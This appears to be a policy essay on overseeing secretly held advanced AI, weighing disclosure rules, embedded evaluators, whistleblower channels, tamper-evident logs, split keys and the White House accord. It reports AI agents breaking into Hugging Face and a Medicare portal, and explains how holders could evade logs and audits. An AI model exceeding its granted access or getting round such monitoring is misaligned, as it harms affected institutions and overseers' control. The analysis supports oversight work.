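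Most proposals for AI disclosure focus on what systems can do, because the people who wrote them mainly fear an AI escaping control. Privacy depends more on how the holder uses the system. A company could publish accurate figures on how well its model identifies anonymous writers without disclosing that it had used the model to identify its own critics.

### Reports on in-house models

Kokotajlo first wants chief executives to state publicly that building AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and that they won't do it even if they can. He also wants rules that would make it impossible to build AGI secretly without breaking that promise. Once a company's models reached certain scores, it would have to keep a public leaderboard showing how well its best internal systems did on every important measure. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company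 was still using in-house.

The company would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it isn't endangering the public. Its employees could criticise the safety case on social media without asking permission. Kokotajlo thinks these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into studying the models. The same small group would still make the decisions, but more people could argue with them. Kokotajlo is less confident in these particular policies than in his general argument.

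If the company in case B obeyed such rules, its secret would be out within days. Researchers would notice that it had a far better model than the one it sells. They could test how well that model identifies people from scraps of text, but they still couldn't see the executives' own searches.

But the executives could also leave the secret model off the list, and outsiders wouldn't know anything was missing. The executives could therefore defeat the rules on their own, but only by lying. The rules would still help the engineer who is thinking of talking to a reporter. At the moment, she has a vague worry about a lawful commercial secret. Under Kokotajlo's rules, she could report that the public leaderboard was false, which would be simple to explain and fairly easy to check.

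Stix and colleagues recommend that, before using a new system in-house, a company give only cleared staff and the relevant government agencies a document describing the system's abilities, test results and safety measures. The company would also set rules on who may use the system and for what. A board and a separate team would supervise in-house use and enforce the rules through technical monitoring and human review. Some of these ideas come from industries that handle dangerous germs, new chemicals and pesticides. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could share this information about their systems with the government in return for energy supplies and better security.

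Whether this design works depends on who appoints the board. If the five people in case B can choose and dismiss its members, the board won't stop them. Telling a government agency about the secret model is more useful, because the regulator the company wants to remove would at least have known about it. Telling the agency doesn't help if the government wants to use the model in the same way.

### A board that Congress creates

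*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to make a single government-run AGI project safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Under its plan, Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or block important decisions, such as whether to train a new model or give an existing one more permissions. Internal auditors would examine how the project handles risk. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people managing them would not be assessing their own work.

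Technical staff would report to the board at regular intervals. They would also report whenever compute, adjusted for better methods, had grown by a set amount or a model showed an ability on an agreed list. The project would have to report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to require a pause. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

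She also proposes a channel for staff who disagree with their leaders. A representative would speak for the employee, who could stay anonymous, and the project would have to resolve the complaint rather than just record it.

The board's legal power is the best part of the plan, because the head of the project couldn't abolish the board alone. But Congress couldn't create a board for a project it didn't know about. The agency in case A never asked Congress for an AGI project, so a law meant to reach that agency would have to cover any government system above a certain level of capability. The law would also need to protect board members' jobs, or the board could end up as powerless as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

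Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending reports of dangerous abilities to the board, selected officials in the executive branch, the auditors and the risk team, all of whom could be in on the secret. Her plan includes preparing for attempts by insiders to seize power, but if the AI got better at finding journalists' sources, this would be reported only if somebody had put that ability on the list of dangerous ones. The agency could defeat this part of the plan by leaving it off the list.

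### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner with standing access to an AI developer's systems and staff. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting such evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, partly because a model can do serious damage while only the company is using it. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone.

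Anthropic began first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them in public.

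METR's November report, which came from an earlier arrangement with Anthropic, is the best evidence so far that outsiders can reveal hidden progress. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, so someone counting chips would probably have missed it.

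The Indian Express says the report also described three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, and a fourth from 2022. Readers therefore learned of the July model three to four months after its training ended, near the low end of Kokotajlo's range of three to nine months.

OpenAI described its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares OpenAI's four evaluators with two of Anthropic's.

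| Evaluator and company | Access | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with roughly the access of the company's risk teams | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a company risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | Can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
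| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models for six weeks, including at least one used only in-house | Can't publish results on in-house models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and the internal workings of models | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

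OpenAI's arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

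Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but he thinks it clearly breaks the pledge. Under Apollo's terms, which he quotes, OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal publicly.

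Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls that last right "meta-transparency", meaning that evaluators can explain the limits of their own work. Transluce will similarly report what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Such reporting is valuable because readers will know roughly what is missing, even if a company hides a fact. Transluce will also give its full findings, including those on in-house models, to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public has to rely on that committee to act on anything alarming.

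How evaluators are paid is another difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic funds the evaluation work of the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

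Probably none of OpenAI's four assessments would uncover the abuse in case B. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will review tests for deception and manipulation, but in case B the developers ask for something wrong and the secret model does exactly what they ask. Even METR's broader access at Anthropic excludes customer data. This protects customers' privacy, but an evaluator with the same access in case B would probably miss the executives' searches of customers' conversations. An evaluator could avoid this problem by examining who ran searches and for what purpose, without reading the conversations.

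The executives in case B could defeat a narrow assessment without help by choosing which models and employees the evaluators see. Real employee-like access would make that harder. An evaluator who could inspect the company's code and see what its chips were doing might ask about a large model that nobody had mentioned, and the executives would then need engineers to help them lie. Evaluators are also more likely than employees to reveal what they find, because exposing problems is their job and, under Anthropic's rules, they can't own shares in the company.

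Outside evaluators would still need time and good tools. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A company with a secret superhuman model could use it to prepare its records, while its evaluators read them with a far weaker AI.

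### Employees who speak up

California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish or silence these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who uses it informed. The engineer in case B may not qualify for protection, and secret profiling isn't a catastrophic risk under this law.

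California's general whistleblower law would protect her better, since it covers any employee who tells a public agency about a suspected crime or breach of regulations. Secret profiling of customers probably breaks state privacy law, so she could report it to the attorney general. The whistleblower law wouldn't clearly protect her if she went to a reporter, as she plans to.

Company policies can help with smaller problems. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* confirms that employees may report to government agencies, and the company has run an anonymous hotline since 2024. The AI Whistleblower Initiative judged the expanded policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's and wants the other companies to publish theirs (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). However, OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations,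 and in case B those teams would answer to the executives the engineer was reporting.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law involving AI, or substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security, to regulators or Congress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. An employee who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

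An analyst in case A has narrower options, because the main law protecting federal whistleblowers excludes the intelligence agencies. Under a 1998 law, she can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If it doesn't, the analyst can go to the committees herself, but she must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency head's security instructions. Deliberately withholding from Congress an important fact about an intelligence activity counts as an urgent concern, so the briefing about "improved analytical tools" might qualify.

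In 2019, an intelligence officer used this route to report President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back after Justice Department lawyers advised that it didn't qualify. The committees learned of the complaint because the inspector general wrote to them. Congress received it about six weeks after the officer filed it, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April.

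That official's independence stopped the administration from burying the complaint. The agency in case A has an extra advantage because its system already reads messages and could warn its leaders that an analyst was preparing to report them. She would need a way to reach the inspector general that the system couldn't monitor, such as an office she could visit without leaving a record. If she gave classified documents to a reporter instead, she could face prosecution, as Snowden does.

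### Logs and the Medicare portal

A log records who used a system, when and for what. To make it tamper-evident, a computer gives each entry a fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes unpredictably if anybody alters the text. Each fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ)

Here rₙ is the nth entry, hₙ is its fingerprint, and H is the public formula that produces fingerprints. If an official deletes entry 500, the later fingerprints no longer match. The agency could recalculate them all to hide the deletion, so every evening it must send the latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as a court. The court couldn't read the entries from the fingerprint, but if the agency later rewrote that day's log, the court could prove it.

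This protects only the entries that somebody made. An agency with its own copy of the weights could run the model on other chips and record nothing. To catch that, inspectors would have to compare the log with the running time of every chip the agency had. A small copy that looked for one reporter's source might use too little computing for inspectors to notice. The holder in case A or B could therefore evade the log unless outsiders also controlled or inspected the hardware.

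A complete log is also of little use if nobody reads it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not discover this until August, and it told the Australian government in September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the breach of an Australian government website among the incidents companies admitted after the attack on Hugging Face.

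OpenAI therefore took roughly two months to learn what its agent had done and about another month to tell the affected government. These delays suggest that disclosure can be slow even when nobody planned the intrusion. A shorter reporting deadline, such as the 72 hours in New York's new law, could reduce only the second delay, because a company can't report what it hasn't found. In case B, the executives would know about their searches immediately but would never report them.

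### Several keys and several institutions

A project could encrypt its weights and divide the key among several institutions, so that no single one could start the model. A simple version uses a straight line. Let s be the key, choose a random number a, and define

f(x) = s + ax

Each institution gets one point on the line. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key where x = 0, but one point alone fits every possible key. A curve with another random term, bx², requires three institutions, and each further term requires one more. (Real systems use whole numbers and remainders so that a single point reveals nothing at all.)

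Suppose five institutions hold points and the agency in case A is one of them. It always approves its own requests, and each of the other four would wrongly approve one abusive request in five. If three approvals are required, 18% of abusive requests get through, only slightly fewer than the 20% that would if a single outsider decided. If four are required, 2.7% get through. The stricter rule would still allow about 99% of proper requests if each outsider approved 95% of them.

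Those figures hold only if the four outsiders judge independently, which they won't if the same president appoints them all. Abusive officials could also reword a request and try again. The greatest weakness is that the agency has the weights before anyone divides the key, so it could keep a copy that doesn't need the key. Dividing the key would work best if an outside body controlled the chips from the start of training.

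Forethought's report on coups recommends sharing access to AI capabilities among several institutions so that no leader has exclusive use of them. Courts, legislators and auditors could then use equally strong AI to examine what the agency does. An auditor could use a model to detect, for instance, that tax inspectors were auditing far more protest organisers than chance would explain. Wider access would also create more opportunities for theft and misuse, but the other institutions could reduce that risk by using a model hosted elsewhere instead of holding its weights themselves. Sharing can't start while the system is secret, though, so the holder can prevent it by not disclosing that the system exists.

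### Telling people afterwards

Police can't warn a suspect before tapping his phone, but they can tell him afterward. American law generally requires notice within 90 days of the end of an ordinary criminal wiretap, unless a judge agrees to postpone it. A similar rule for AI could require notice to anyone a system had singled out, perhaps after a year, unless an independent judge approved a longer delay.

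The organiser in case A would have learned from such a notice that his audit might not be bad luck. He could then have challenged it in court with evidence he currently has no way to get. If the agency's model had read everyone's messages, the government would have to notify the whole country, which would amount to publishing the programme. The agency could therefore keep the programme secret only until a known date, not permanently.

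An agency responsible for notifying its targets could fail to send the notices, and the targets wouldn't know that any were missing. A court that approves each target could send the notices from its own list instead. To keep someone from being notified, the agency would then have to bypass the court entirely, which it couldn't pass off as a clerical mistake.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

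The accord has had some effect. OpenAI presents its November assessments as part of its commitments under the accord, and Anthropic mentions it in announcing METR's access. But Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme may satisfy the accord even though it doesn't satisfy Altman's pledge. If so, a company can meet its commitments to the White House without letting any outsider see its systems as an employee does. Tom's Guide points out that the companies still have considerable control over what evaluators see and can publish.

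A lawsuit is harder for a company to control. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents, and OpenAI can't choose the judge. But the suit followed incidents that were already public, and an auditor might find a problem earlier.

The company in case B could sign the accord, hire an auditor to examine its public model, and keep the secret one out of the audit. It could also withdraw at any time. The accord does even less about case A, because only companies make promises in it, not intelligence agencies. Even if the contractor that trained the agency's model had signed, the natural person to complain about a breach would be the president, who already knows about the system in case A.
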